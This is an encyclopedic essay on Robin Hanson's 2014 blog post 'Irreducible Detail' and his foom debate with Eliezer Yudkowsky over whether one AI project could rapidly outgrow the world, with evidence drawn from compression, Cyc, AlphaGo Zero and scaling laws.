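# Robin Hanson's "Irreducible Detail" and the case against AI foom

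## The debate over a local intelligence explosion

"Irreducible Detail" is a short blog post that the American economist Robin Hanson published in July 2014. He argues that minds get their power from a great many particular tools, so no single discovery is likely to let one small artificial intelligence (AI) project outgrow the rest of the world. The post is part of a long dispute between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over "foom", a fast, local rise in capability that lets one initially small project outmatch everyone else.

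The idea behind foom dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine that far surpassed humans at all such work could therefore design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky worked on this prospect at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher. In 2008 the two shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, and in November and December they debated foom there in dozens of posts. They debated live on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. MIRI published the posts and a transcript as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On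 AI Takeoff Speeds* that the exchange has roughly the standing among transhumanists of the Lincoln-Douglas debates.

### Fast, and local

Yudkowsky defined his terms in December 2008 (Hanson and Yudkowsky, p. 235). "Fast" meant "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". "FOOM" meant "way the hell smarter than anything else around", and able to deliver quickly the advances that would take humans decades. He soon relaxed the timescale, saying his argument would still hold if a foom took two years (p. 403). Hanson answered that if the machine became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret that long (p. 408).

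Hanson expected rapid change. He identified a few past moments when growth suddenly sped up, including the arrival of humans, farming and industry. From their pattern, he guessed that the next shift would take a few years at most and would leave the economy doubling every week to month (p. 22). World output now doubles about every 25 years, by Alexander's figure, while an economy that doubled monthly would grow about four thousand times larger in a year.

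Hanson doubted that one project would capture the growth. He told the Jane Street audience that the key debate was about "how local that rate of change might start", rather than about the eventual rate (p. 471). He gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would jump without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky to put the chance above 10% (p. 26). Even so, he thought the possibility deserved some people's full-time attention (p. 438).

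Hanson expected growth to be shared partly because first movers had taken a smaller share with each of those earlier shifts. Early humans displaced their rivals because other species could not copy them. He estimated that farming spread about half by conquest and half by imitation. Edinburgh gained something from being early to industry, but it needed suppliers and customers elsewhere, and other places could copy it (pp. 439–440). Yudkowsky thought these were the wrong comparisons. In his view, nothing in economic history closely resembled a machine that rewrites itself, and if a comparison was needed, the closest was the origin of life or of human intelligence.

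Alexander describes the 2008 debate as a dispute over whether AI progress would be gradual or lightning-fast. That description better fits the later argument between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A world economy that doubles monthly is growing fast by any ordinary standard, but as Hanson pointed out at Jane Street, a project that needs a year to pull ahead would be slow in such an economy (p. 484).

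### Yudkowsky's case: a few deep insights

Much of the argument relied on a distinction between architecture and content. Architecture is the overall design that organises a system's parts and determines how the whole learns. In a restaurant kitchen, this includes the arrangement of stations and the way new cooks learn from experienced ones. Content is the system's knowledge, such as the kitchen's recipes and which fishmonger to trust. A module is a tool that works well on some range of tasks but not on all of them. Skill with sauces, for example, helps with many dishes but not with bread.

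Yudkowsky wrote that "intelligence is mostly about architecture" and that architecture "is mostly about deep insights" (p. 406). In his view, intelligence was the ability to learn many things, and a system with the right design could learn the content for itself. At Jane Street he supported this with an argument from biology. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, of which he took at least 90% to be junk, and its thirty thousand or so genes have to specify the whole body, so the design of the brain must be fairly compact (p. 444). This is a good argument about architecture, but it leaves open how much a brain must learn before it is useful, which was the question Hanson cared about.

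Yudkowsky estimated that the field was missing "probably about ten" insights, definitely not one and not a thousand (p. 445). He had looked through an encyclopedia of cognitive science and Judea Pearl's work on causality, and asked how many more ideas of that size the field seemed to need. He admitted that this was one of his more intuitive arguments. A few minutes later, when Hanson said that a machine in a basement would need a whole series of architectural advantages to beat the world, Yudkowsky replied that "you just need one or two" (p. 450). Later he imagined a project with five insights of its own and ten or so that others had published (p. 486). These figures need not conflict, since the field can be missing more ideas than one team must hold alone. But all of them are guesses, and the scenario depends heavily on them.

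The next step in the case is that self-improvement compounds. Suppose an AI stores its memories with algorithm X, and someone asks it to write a better one. If it succeeds, it can install the new algorithm in itself and work on the next problem with an improved mind (p. 240). Yudkowsky compared this with reinvesting interest. If a bond pays m dollars a year and the owner spends every payment, the total paid after t years is y = m·t, which grows linearly. If the owner instead uses each payment to buy more bonds, growth depends on the amount already accumulated, so dy/dt = m·y and the total grows exponentially as y = e^(m·t) (p. 245).

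He did not think such an equation could describe a real AI. He argued that human progress already runs through a long chain of such processes, from brains to science to technology, and that when the end of the chain feeds back into its beginning, the result "should either flatline or blow up" (p. 249). He thought only a very particular law of diminishing returns would give something in between. One of his examples of flatlining was a compiler that optimises its own code, which gets a single boost in speed. Another was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that improved some of its own rules of thumb and then stalled (p. 248).

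In a later technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the question as one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and borrowed a number from nuclear physics: k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, ran at k = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had given the same k on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

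For AI, a k below one would mean a fizzle. A k slightly above one would look like ordinary economic growth that speeds up as machines take over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. A k well above one, with improvements that take effect at once, would be foom. An AI could get there because it could rewrite its software, or buy or steal more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

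This also explains why he expected the growth to stay in one place. Nobody can install an improved memory algorithm in a human brain, so the first cascade of improvements is confined to the machine that produced it (p. 250). Other teams might read about the ideas, but doing so would not upgrade their brains.

Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, yet the total usually grows only exponentially. A model that includes just two of those factors and leaves out diminishing returns can produce an explosion. For a real foom, he argued, "that loop needs to be real strong" (p. 398). He was right that the equations alone can't show whether a foom would happen. That depends on how large the returns to a better mind design are, and Yudkowsky's main evidence on that question was biological.

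### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees diverged about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have built much new machinery. Their brains have nearly the same areas (p. 447), but the human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and its prefrontal cortex six times (p. 244). Yet only humans have science and industry, and chimpanzees play no part in the economy. Adding more chimpanzees would not make up the difference, since four chimpanzees together do not equal one human (p. 264).

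Yudkowsky argued from this history that evolution did not have to work exponentially harder for each further gain in cognitive performance, since going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Humans then made all their later progress without being able to enlarge or rewire their own brains, so he reasoned that an AI that could do both should improve faster.

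Hanson replied that the small change mattered because it let insights accumulate "socially rather than in the genes" (p. 455), once humans had language and could use it to transmit culture. Those accumulated insights account for most of the difference between a modern society and a band of early humans. If someone gave a group of people a better brain design and left them alone in a forest, he said, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them (p. 449).

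Yudkowsky reasonably answered that researchers have raised apes among humans, and the apes did not absorb human culture as children do. He mentioned Kanzi (a bonobo, though Yudkowsky called him a chimpanzee), who learned a surprising amount by watching lessons meant for his mother but still did not learn to do science (p. 455). So the capacity to absorb culture must lie largely in the brain. Hanson suggested that apes mainly lack the willingness to work together and take instruction (pp. 449, 463). That may be part of the explanation, but it is hard to believe that such willingness would be enough for a chimpanzee to do physics.

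But Hanson could concede the point about brains and keep his conclusion. He granted that something powerful had changed with humans, but asked, "How many more of those are there?" (p. 450). One such change in hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution does not show that several more are within reach of a single team. Yudkowsky responded that a second change might not be necessary, because a machine that could learn as humans do, at the speed of computer chips, could read most of our accumulated knowledge off the internet (pp. 453–454).

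Christiano later raised a different objection, which Alexander quotes. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so simple changes that would have made them far better at both could go unused for a long time. AI developers select for usefulness, so they should find such changes as they go. Yudkowsky partly granted this. The objection weakens the comparison as a basis for forecasting a sudden jump, but it does not affect his narrower point that a modest difference in brains can matter enormously.

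### Hanson's case: thousands of small ones

Hanson opened the 2008 exchange with a test case, the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. He led a skilled team that did this for years, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. If a tight loop of self-improvement were enough, Engelbart's group should have raced ahead. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

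Hanson doubted that a few more key ideas would have saved Engelbart's project, since tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users (p. 10). Yudkowsky found the comparison of a computer mouse with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting" (p. 44), because Engelbart's tools never changed the brains of the people who used them. That difference is real, but Engelbart's case still counts against the general idea that being first into a loop of improvement is enough to win.

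Hanson agreed in 2008 that people might build AI directly from "a few big and lots of little insights" (p. 25), but he thought the big ones were rare and too weak to let a small project overtake the rest of the world. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutually improving tools had ever lastingly changed the growth rate of the world economy (pp. 3–4). Studies of innovation mostly found small gains. Locomotives, for example, became faster and more efficient through many small steps (p. 483).

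In 2010 Hanson made the same point by comparing minds to cities. The land under New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, which nobody fully understands. Nobody expects a genius to discover the theory of cities, build a perfect one in the desert and take over the world with the profits, because "what makes cities work well is mostly getting lots of details right" (p. 233).

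"The Betterness Explosion", a 2011 post, is the most mocking version of the argument. Hanson imagines someone who discovers a general theory of being better at everything and uses it to improve himself, then the theory, then his business or his army, until he rules the world. The story sounds silly because there is little reason to expect one theory to explain how to make better jokes, investments and weapons. Hanson held that the theory of intelligence foom requires is much the same thing. Such theories may exist, but they are unlikely to add great power.

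The comparison works only if "intelligence" is a label for many separate abilities. Good tea and good cars share no mechanism, but chemistry and biology both use the experimental method. Yudkowsky argued at Jane Street that a "core trick called learning" is behind both sciences (p. 482). People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, though Hanson replied that this correlation could have more ordinary causes, such as people who are clever in different ways marrying each other (p. 481). Neither man had evidence that could settle the question. The post is better read as Hanson's demand that believers in a general mechanism show there is one.

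Hanson did name one way a local jump could happen. Engineers might scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer. The copy would be useless until it was correct, and then it would work as well as a person. If computers were cheap enough, the first team to make a correct copy could suddenly create a great many workers (pp. 461–462). Hanson thought it relatively unlikely that computers would be that cheap by then. The exception fits his view quite well, since an emulation receives all the content of a human mind at once and nobody has to assemble it.

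Hanson's and Yudkowsky's expectations differed enough to be tested. As Yudkowsky summarised it, Hanson expected a large, varied population of AIs, each good in its own field, to trade knowledge and skills while the whole economy accelerated (pp. 275–276). Yudkowsky did not think this could happen. Human-like performance in biology research alone, he wrote, would be like a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs (p. 277). He also ruled out the possibility that programmers could smoothly push an AI to somewhat beyond human level without it ever gaining insight into its own workings and taking off (p. 275).

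The line between architecture and content was unclear throughout the debate. At Jane Street, Hanson noticed that what he called content Yudkowsky might call architecture, and added that "if it's a million little pieces, architecture is kind of—content" (p. 455). The disagreement was then more about how many pieces a powerful mind needs, and whether a few of them account for most of its ability, than about whether architecture or content matters more.

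The debate then paused until the summer of 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he took seriously the possibility of one project gaining a decisive lead. The book prompted Hanson to return to the subject, and "Irreducible Detail" appeared that July.

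## What the post argues

*Irreducible Detail* almost certainly appeared on 31 July 2014. Hanson published it in July, and at 7 p.m. on the day of publication he added a link to Peter McCluskey's blog post *AGI Foom* (2014), which is dated 31 July.

The post is short, and AI comes up only in its last two paragraphs. Hanson begins with scientific theories in general. Even all our best theories together leave much unexplained, and modellers put the remainder into a "noise" term. Since people keep finding new theories, it might seem that theories will one day predict everything. Hanson thinks they won't, because some of the theories we already have imply limits on what any later one could do. He then extends the idea to minds. Set out in order, the argument has five steps:

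1. In several fields, established theory itself implies that nobody can predict much of the important detail cheaply.
2. Intelligence is similar. Most of what we have learned about it suggests that being smart depends mainly on having many powerful modules, none of them fully general. The architecture that organises them can make some difference, but mostly a small one compared with having more and better modules.
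3. Where software firms compete, most ways to improve a module or find a new one cost more than they would earn.
4. If most of the value in intelligence comes from accumulating many expensive parts, there may well be no powerful general theory whose discovery would revolutionise AI and give the first project to find it an overwhelming advantage.
5. Foom is therefore unlikely.

The hedges in these steps are Hanson's own, though the numbering is not. Steps 2 and 3 claim only that something is mostly true, and step 4 is conditional. Hanson also calls the argument his main reason for being sceptical about foom, so he may have others. Because foom would need only one exception to steps 2 and 3, the argument can make it less likely but can't rule it out.

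### Five kinds of costly detail

Step 1 rests on five examples, which differ in why detail is hard to obtain. In thermodynamics, the reason is physical. Anyone can predict the pressure of the gas in a bottle, but to learn the exact state of its molecules, an observer has to use up a great deal of order elsewhere (Hanson's term is negentropy). The gas's entropy determines how much. Hanson writes that if thermodynamics is right, no general theory will ever reduce that amount.

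Hanson argues that competition among traders limits prediction in finance. Theory helps predict the overall distribution of returns, but anyone who could cheaply predict a particular share's price would make a fortune, and their trading would move the price until the opportunity was gone. He infers that the ability must usually cost more than it earns. He reasons similarly about innovation. Economists can predict many features of growth, but a cheap theory that revealed most inventions well in advance would be very profitable, and people would use it to introduce them sooner.

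Codes are designed to be hard to break. There are a great many possible codes and ways to look for weaknesses, so code-breakers have to know many specific things, and Hanson doubts that any general method could break every code. Species in an ecosystem are hard to predict because each fits the others around it. Natural selection explains why a flower's shape suits the beak of the bird that feeds from it, but predicting the flower's shape requires knowing about the bird. This is the least secure of the five examples because it relies on what most ecologists "strongly suspect".

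A commenter under the post objected that the examples mix two types of system. Some have a constant, inherent limit on prediction. Others are "red queen" systems, named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in place, in which a new theory changes the system until it is as unpredictable as before. The commenter did not sort the five cases, but thermodynamics clearly has a fixed limit, while markets and codes adapt. Ecosystems are harder to classify, since species adapt to one another but not to ecologists' theories.

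Beckage and colleagues (2012) drew a related distinction about computational irreducibility, which means that nobody can work out a system's behaviour faster than by following it step by step. They argued that irreducibility in physical systems comes from the interactions of many components, and that evolution and differences between individuals add to it in living and social systems.

The commenter's objection matters for foom because a fixed limit binds everyone, including the first project to find a new theory, while an adaptive limit takes hold only when others respond. The first trader with a better model, for example, can make money until rivals catch up. Hanson's wording is consistent with this, since he writes that "there just can't be many who often have such an ability", and foom requires only one. Finance and cryptography give good reason to think that a powerful new theory would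 lose much of its advantage once everyone had adjusted to it, but Hanson needs a stronger result. Whether rivals would adjust in time depends on how AI projects compete.

### What "incompressible" means

Hanson concludes from his examples that the universe is "chock full of important irreducible incompressible detail". He doesn't define "irreducible" or "incompressible", but the second has an exact meaning in mathematics. For a fixed computer and programming language, the complexity K(x) of a string x of n bits (ones and zeros) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. The string is compressible by k bits if K(x) ≤ n − k, and otherwise it is incompressible by k bits. A string of a million zeros is highly compressible, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly isn't.

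Most strings, like the coin tosses, can't be shortened much. A counting example, which is not in Hanson's post, shows why. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^990 = 2^991 − 1 possible descriptions of 990 bits or fewer. Each description produces at most one string, so the share of strings that can be shortened by ten bits or more is less than 2^991 / 2^1000, or 1 in 512. By the same count, fewer than 1 in 500,000 can be shortened by twenty. A cleverer programmer can't improve on this, because there are too few short descriptions for all the strings.

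Hanson's argument relies on a looser, economic idea. He means important facts about a system that no short general theory lets anyone predict with little effort. Detail can be irreducible in this sense and still be compressible. For example, a cipher can turn a short secret key into a billion bits that look random. The string is highly compressible because the key and the cipher program together describe every bit, but predicting it without the key may take a prohibitive amount of computation.

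Information can also be hard to compress but easy to acquire. The numbers in a phone book are close to incompressible, because no theory would let anyone work them out from the names, yet anyone can copy the book in seconds. This case matters more for AI. Even if a powerful mind has to contain a vast amount of incompressible detail, that detail may be easy to acquire if a machine can read or copy it.

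The counting argument also doesn't show whether any particular system is compressible. The digits of pi look patternless, but a short program prints them. No program can find the shortest description of every string, so failing to find a pattern does not prove that there is none. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, similarly caution against declaring something unpredictable too early. They criticise the usual division of prediction error into reducible and irreducible parts, because what anyone can predict depends on the information they have. This criticism applies only weakly to thermodynamics, but much more strongly to the ecologists' suspicion about ecosystems.

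### A complicated world and a simple learner

The post's weakest point is the move from step 1 to step 2. In all five examples, someone tries to predict the details of a system, whereas the claim about intelligence is about the predictor. A world full of detail limits what any mind can foresee, but that doesn't imply that a mind needs a complicated method to learn the detail.

Linear regression, the standard way to fit a straight line to data, takes a few lines of code and works on house prices as well as on crop yields. The slope of the line has to come from the data each time, and no theory of regression could supply it in advance. Hanson's ecosystems are similar. Nobody can predict the species of a rainforest from first principles, but the process that produced them, inheritance with variation and selection, can be described in one sentence. That process took billions of years, so a simple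 method can still be slow. Yudkowsky could therefore accept step 1 in full. He claimed that a compact architecture could learn the world's content, which is compatible with there being a great deal of content to learn.

Hanson partly answers this by remarking that the brain's modules would not work well in all possible universes, although they often do in ours. The counting argument supports this remark. Almost all strings are incompressible, so no method can find patterns in most of them, and any learner that succeeds must rely on assumptions that happen to suit its world. But those assumptions might be few and broad, such as that things close together tend to be alike, or they might amount to thousands of separate tricks. Hanson's argument requires thousands, and step 1 does not show that there are that many.

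Readers noticed both the argument's appeal and this gap. In *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, a thread on the LessWrong forum that collected the best arguments against AI risk, one contributor called Hanson's post the best single article against foom. Another agreed that intelligence must be very modular but doubted that this greatly affected the debate. This contributor argued that if people can build a module that creates modules, that module can probably also create an improved version of itself, and how fast and how far it could improve is still an open question.

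In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala asks how much more capable than humans AI could become and, separately, how easily it could get there. He cites writers who argue from limits on prediction to limits on intelligence, including the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who pointed out how quickly uncertainty accumulates when one forecasts further ahead. Hanson's step 1 bears on how capable AI could become. The limit it describes applies to every mind but may be far above human level, and an AI would need only to predict better than its rivals. Foom depends at least as much on how easily an AI could get there, and Hanson has to rely on steps 2 and 3 to address that.

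Step 2 needs evidence about brains and software. Hanson offered some in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that the researcher Luke Muehlhauser quotes. Hanson wrote that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly for performance in sixty years of AI research, and that proposals for new architectures were becoming rarer. He again compared brains to ecosystems and economies, in which architecture matters less than "a mass of capable detail". The history of AI supports step 2 better than the comparison does, because it is at least evidence about minds and machines.

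Step 3 is sound economics at present costs. Firms make the improvements that are profitable, so most of the remaining ones aren't. But an AI that made the search for improvements much cheaper would change those costs, and believers in foom expect such an AI. Step 5 needs the further premise that no project could win without a general theory. A project might win by having far more computers than anyone else, or by making the first working copy of a human brain, which Hanson himself had allowed as an exception.

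### McCluskey's evidence

McCluskey's post supplies some of the evidence that Hanson's lacks. Hanson recommended it as "thoughtful commentary", but McCluskey wrote it in response to Bostrom. Three days earlier, in his *Book review* of *Superintelligence*, he had complained that Bostrom gave an implausibly high probability to AI going from human level to more powerful than all of humanity within days, and made little attempt to check this against past cases. *AGI Foom* was McCluskey's attempt at such a check (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He asked whether past gains in intelligence and software had come from a few big insights or many small ones, and whether returns to effort had diminished. He distrusted arguments built on one favourite comparison, so he gathered as many comparisons as he could.

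McCluskey gave most weight to data compression, which several researchers consider a good model of intelligence because a program has to find patterns in data to shorten it. On the Calgary Corpus, a standard set of test files, compression improved by 20% over the first seven years of records but by less than 2% over the four years between the last two records. He took this as clear evidence against increasing returns, and as weak evidence against both extremes on the size of insights. However, any such set of files probably contains some incompressible detail, so gains have to shrink as programs approach that limit, however good the ideas behind them are. The slowdown could therefore reflect a limit in the files rather than any difficulty in building a better learner.

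His next best evidence was the Flynn effect, the long rise in average scores on intelligence tests. He took the steadiness of the rise as clear evidence that a few big insights didn't cause it. This is also open to doubt, since one important change in how people think would raise the average gradually if it spread gradually. And the rise didn't come from redesigning brains, which was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

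The evidence from other software was more mixed. McCluskey used a survey of six fields by the researcher Katja Grace. Across competitions in 2007, 2009 and 2011, the time taken by programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true fell by 19% a year. Their erratic progress suggested a moderate number of medium-sized insights. In chess, better software contributed about as much as better hardware. The software gains came in fewer and bigger steps, but none was big compared with the total progress over fifty years.

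He also thought that Hanson's history of economic growth justified only a weak prediction of a slow to moderate takeoff. Given how software differs from brains, he thought Yudkowsky's rarer events, such as the first replicator and the arrival of language, were better comparisons. He could not tell whether the example of language implied faster or slower growth than Hanson expected. His overall forecast was moderate and quite uncertain, with a one-time change to faster growth when software reached human level. In Hanson's favour, he added that an AI whose abilities improve unevenly will keep some weaknesses for longer, giving humans or less general software more chance to exploit them.

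In a comment addressed to Hanson, McCluskey argued that software in a good number of fields was improving at close to the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, on top of the gains from hardware. An AI made of many specialised modules should therefore improve faster than Moore's law in many fields at once, even before anyone took advantage of how easily software can be copied. He did not know whether that meant a faster or slower transition than Hanson had suggested. But his argument implies that a mind could consist of thousands of separate parts and still improve quickly, if enough of them improve at the same time.

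## Must the detail be built piece by piece?

Thousands of separate parts could improve together if a single process made them all. Jacob Cannell, a writer on LessWrong, raised this objection to Hanson's post in 2015. He agreed that an adult brain contains many specialised modules. But he argued that a very general learning system forms them during a person's life, so counting the modules doesn't show how many things evolution or an engineer has to design. He still accepted Hanson's view that AI progress comes from many mostly independent advances.

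### Where a brain's modules come from

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell (2015) contrasted two theories. According to the "evolved modularity" theory, genes specify most of the mind's machinery, including separate programs for recognising faces or choosing mates. Cannell preferred the theory that genes supply a learning and reward system, a rough initial layout and a few simple circuits, and that the brain learns the rest from experience.

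Cannell's best evidence was a 2000 experiment in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That area developed the edge-detecting cells typical of visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though not quite as well as usual. Cannell also pointed to blind people who navigate by listening to the echoes of clicks, which they process largely in cortex that sighted people use for vision.

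Hanson offered a partial answer in a later post about how brains evolved. He suggested that a general brain might hold many more modules than any one task needs, along with some simple ways to search for useful combinations. Spare modules would explain why people often recover abilities after brain damage. They explain the ferrets less well, since the sound area would already have needed modules suited to vision. A large set of modules with a general search method is also much closer to Cannell's theory than the 2014 post was.

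Hanson made a stronger point in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. A program of 100,000 lines may spend 90% of its running time on 100 of them. A brain runs all its parts at once, so the equivalent of those 100 lines would fill 90% of its volume. Someone who explained that 90% might understand very little of the whole design. The size of the genome doesn't rule out a design this detailed. At 40 characters a line, 100,000 lines take up about four megabytes, and Yudkowsky himself estimated that there could be up to 75 megabytes of useful DNA for the whole body. The ferret experiments are good evidence that much of the cortex learns in a general way, but they don't show that the complete learning system is simple.

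### What test scores can't show

Hanson had already argued that the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests needn't come from a single general faculty. In 2014 he added another explanation, that each task uses many modules, so scores would correlate even if people's modules varied independently.

Suppose there are 100 modules, each varying independently and equally from person to person, and a person's score on a task is the sum of their values for the modules the task uses. If each task uses 50 modules chosen at random, two tasks share 25 on average. With a variance of 1 per module, each score has a variance of 50 and the shared modules give a covariance of about 25, so the correlation is about 25/50, or 0.5, even though no module is general.

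The psychologist Godfrey Thomson published a model of this kind in 1916. Cosma Shalizi revived it in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) to show that thousands of independent abilities can look like one common factor. He also generated random sets of positive correlations between five imaginary tests. On average, a single factor described 47% of the variance, compared with typically about a third on real intelligence tests.

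Under Thomson's model, narrow tests should correlate weakly with everything else, because the correlation would fall to about 0.1 if each task drew on only 10 of the 100 modules. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests are closely related to the common factor. Even if the model is right, it only removes an argument for a general faculty. It fits equally well with modules that evolution built one at a time and modules that a single learning process formed.

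### Cyc and AlphaGo Zero

AI offers more direct tests, because engineers have tried both approaches. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, was the most determined attempt to put the detail in by hand. His earlier program Eurisko had stalled, and he concluded that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. His team therefore wrote facts and rules in a logical language, hoping eventually to have enough for a machine to read and learn for itself. The company that runs Cyc now counts about 25 million such statements.

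Hanson praised Cyc in December 2008 for its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration". He expected machines that could use it to be feasible well before machines that could use ordinary human writing. Yudkowsky thought nearly all of Cyc was bogus. He proposed replacing the English names in an AI's database with random strings and seeing what the AI could still do. A chess program would play just as well, but he thought the test would show that Cyc contained almost no knowledge of the real world. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or content of the wrong kind.

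Language models then learned from ordinary writing without needing Cyc. Cyc still has customers, and people can check its reasoning step by step, but systems that learn have overtaken it at almost everything else. Lenat was right that a capable AI needs to know a great deal, but he and Hanson were wrong to expect that people would have to enter so much of it first.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, went to the opposite extreme. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned by playing against itself, starting with only the rules of Go. It reached superhuman strength in three days and went on to become the strongest version yet.

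Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence for his side. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, the kind of content that was supposed to slow a newcomer down, and the program had improved. He also stressed that Go programs had taken only two years to go from never seriously threatening a professional to far surpassing all of them, without self-improvement in his sense.

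Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He granted that architecture can matter a lot within a single simple tool, but said most real problems need complicated combinations of tools. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of the strongest broad systems, once they existed.

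This was a fair reply in 2017. Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice, and few jobs are like that. When DeepMind took on the messier video game StarCraft II, its program AlphaStar began by imitating human players. But the broad systems that Hanson had named as a test arrived within a few years.

### One architecture, many skills

Most large language models use variants of a single architecture, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. In the first and longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of mostly human text. After each batch, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the correct tokens more likely. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from this training to translate, answer questions, do some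 arithmetic and write simple code, without anyone building a separate module for each skill.

The method can be short. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT defines and trains a small version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in about 600 lines of code, plus standard software libraries. The trained model has 124 million parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. In computer vision, too, large trained networks displaced programs with hand-designed edge and shape detectors, according to a 2026 Econlib review of Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*.

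Scaling laws describe how prediction improves as models grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (strictly, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token). N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A and B determine how much a small model or a small data set adds to the loss, and a and b determine how quickly those additions shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

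Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in the original fit and corrected it to E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The best-known model in the 2022 work, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Doubling the parameters while keeping the same data cuts the middle term, the size penalty, by about 21% to 0.0640, but it cuts the loss by less than 1%, to 1.9564.

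E is close to what Hanson means by irreducible detail. It is the part of text that no model can predict from what came before, such as the digits of a stranger's phone number. Its value is an extrapolation, and it depends on the texts and on how the software divides them into tokens. But even a model whose loss equaled E would have no obvious limit on its skill, because a model can be excellent at mathematics without guessing which example an author will use next.

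The formula covers only the first stage of training, and developers have since added others. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kinds more likely. Since 2024, developers have also relied heavily on trial and error with problems whose answers a computer can check. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) rewarded a model only for correct answers and the required format, and gave it no worked solutions to copy in that stage. The model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Models also now do much more calculation before answering hard questions.

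These later stages support both sides of the argument. The learning method is still general, and it can find ways of reasoning that nobody wrote down. But someone has to supply suitable tasks and a way to grade the results, and for many kinds of work this has to be done field by field, as Hanson would expect.

### Many skills behind a smooth curve

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that a smooth scaling curve could come equally from a great many separate skills or from steady growth in one general ability. In their model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and learns the most frequently useful skills first. If the usefulness of the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k^(a+1), the loss still to be removed after the network has learned n skills is roughly proportional to 1/n^a. If each skill takes up about the same number of parameters,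 n grows in proportion to the total number of parameters, N, and the remaining loss has the same form as the A/N^a term in the scaling law.

When a is 0.3478, doubling the number of skills removes about 21% of the remaining loss, just as doubling the parameters did for Chinchilla. Each skill arrives suddenly, but the total improvement looks smooth because there are many skills and each contributes little. The researchers demonstrated this on an artificial set of separate puzzles. In real language models, they found groups of predictions that looked like distinct skills, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence.

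If the model is roughly right, Hanson could be correct that competence consists of thousands of narrow parts, but wrong about how hard they are to add. An AI would learn them in a single training run, without anyone having to list them. It would still have gaps, because it would learn rarely useful skills last, and a skill that seldom matters in ordinary text may matter a great deal to an employer. Econlib describes a related model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which greater scale raises average performance but unpredictable errors persist.

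### Looking inside the networks

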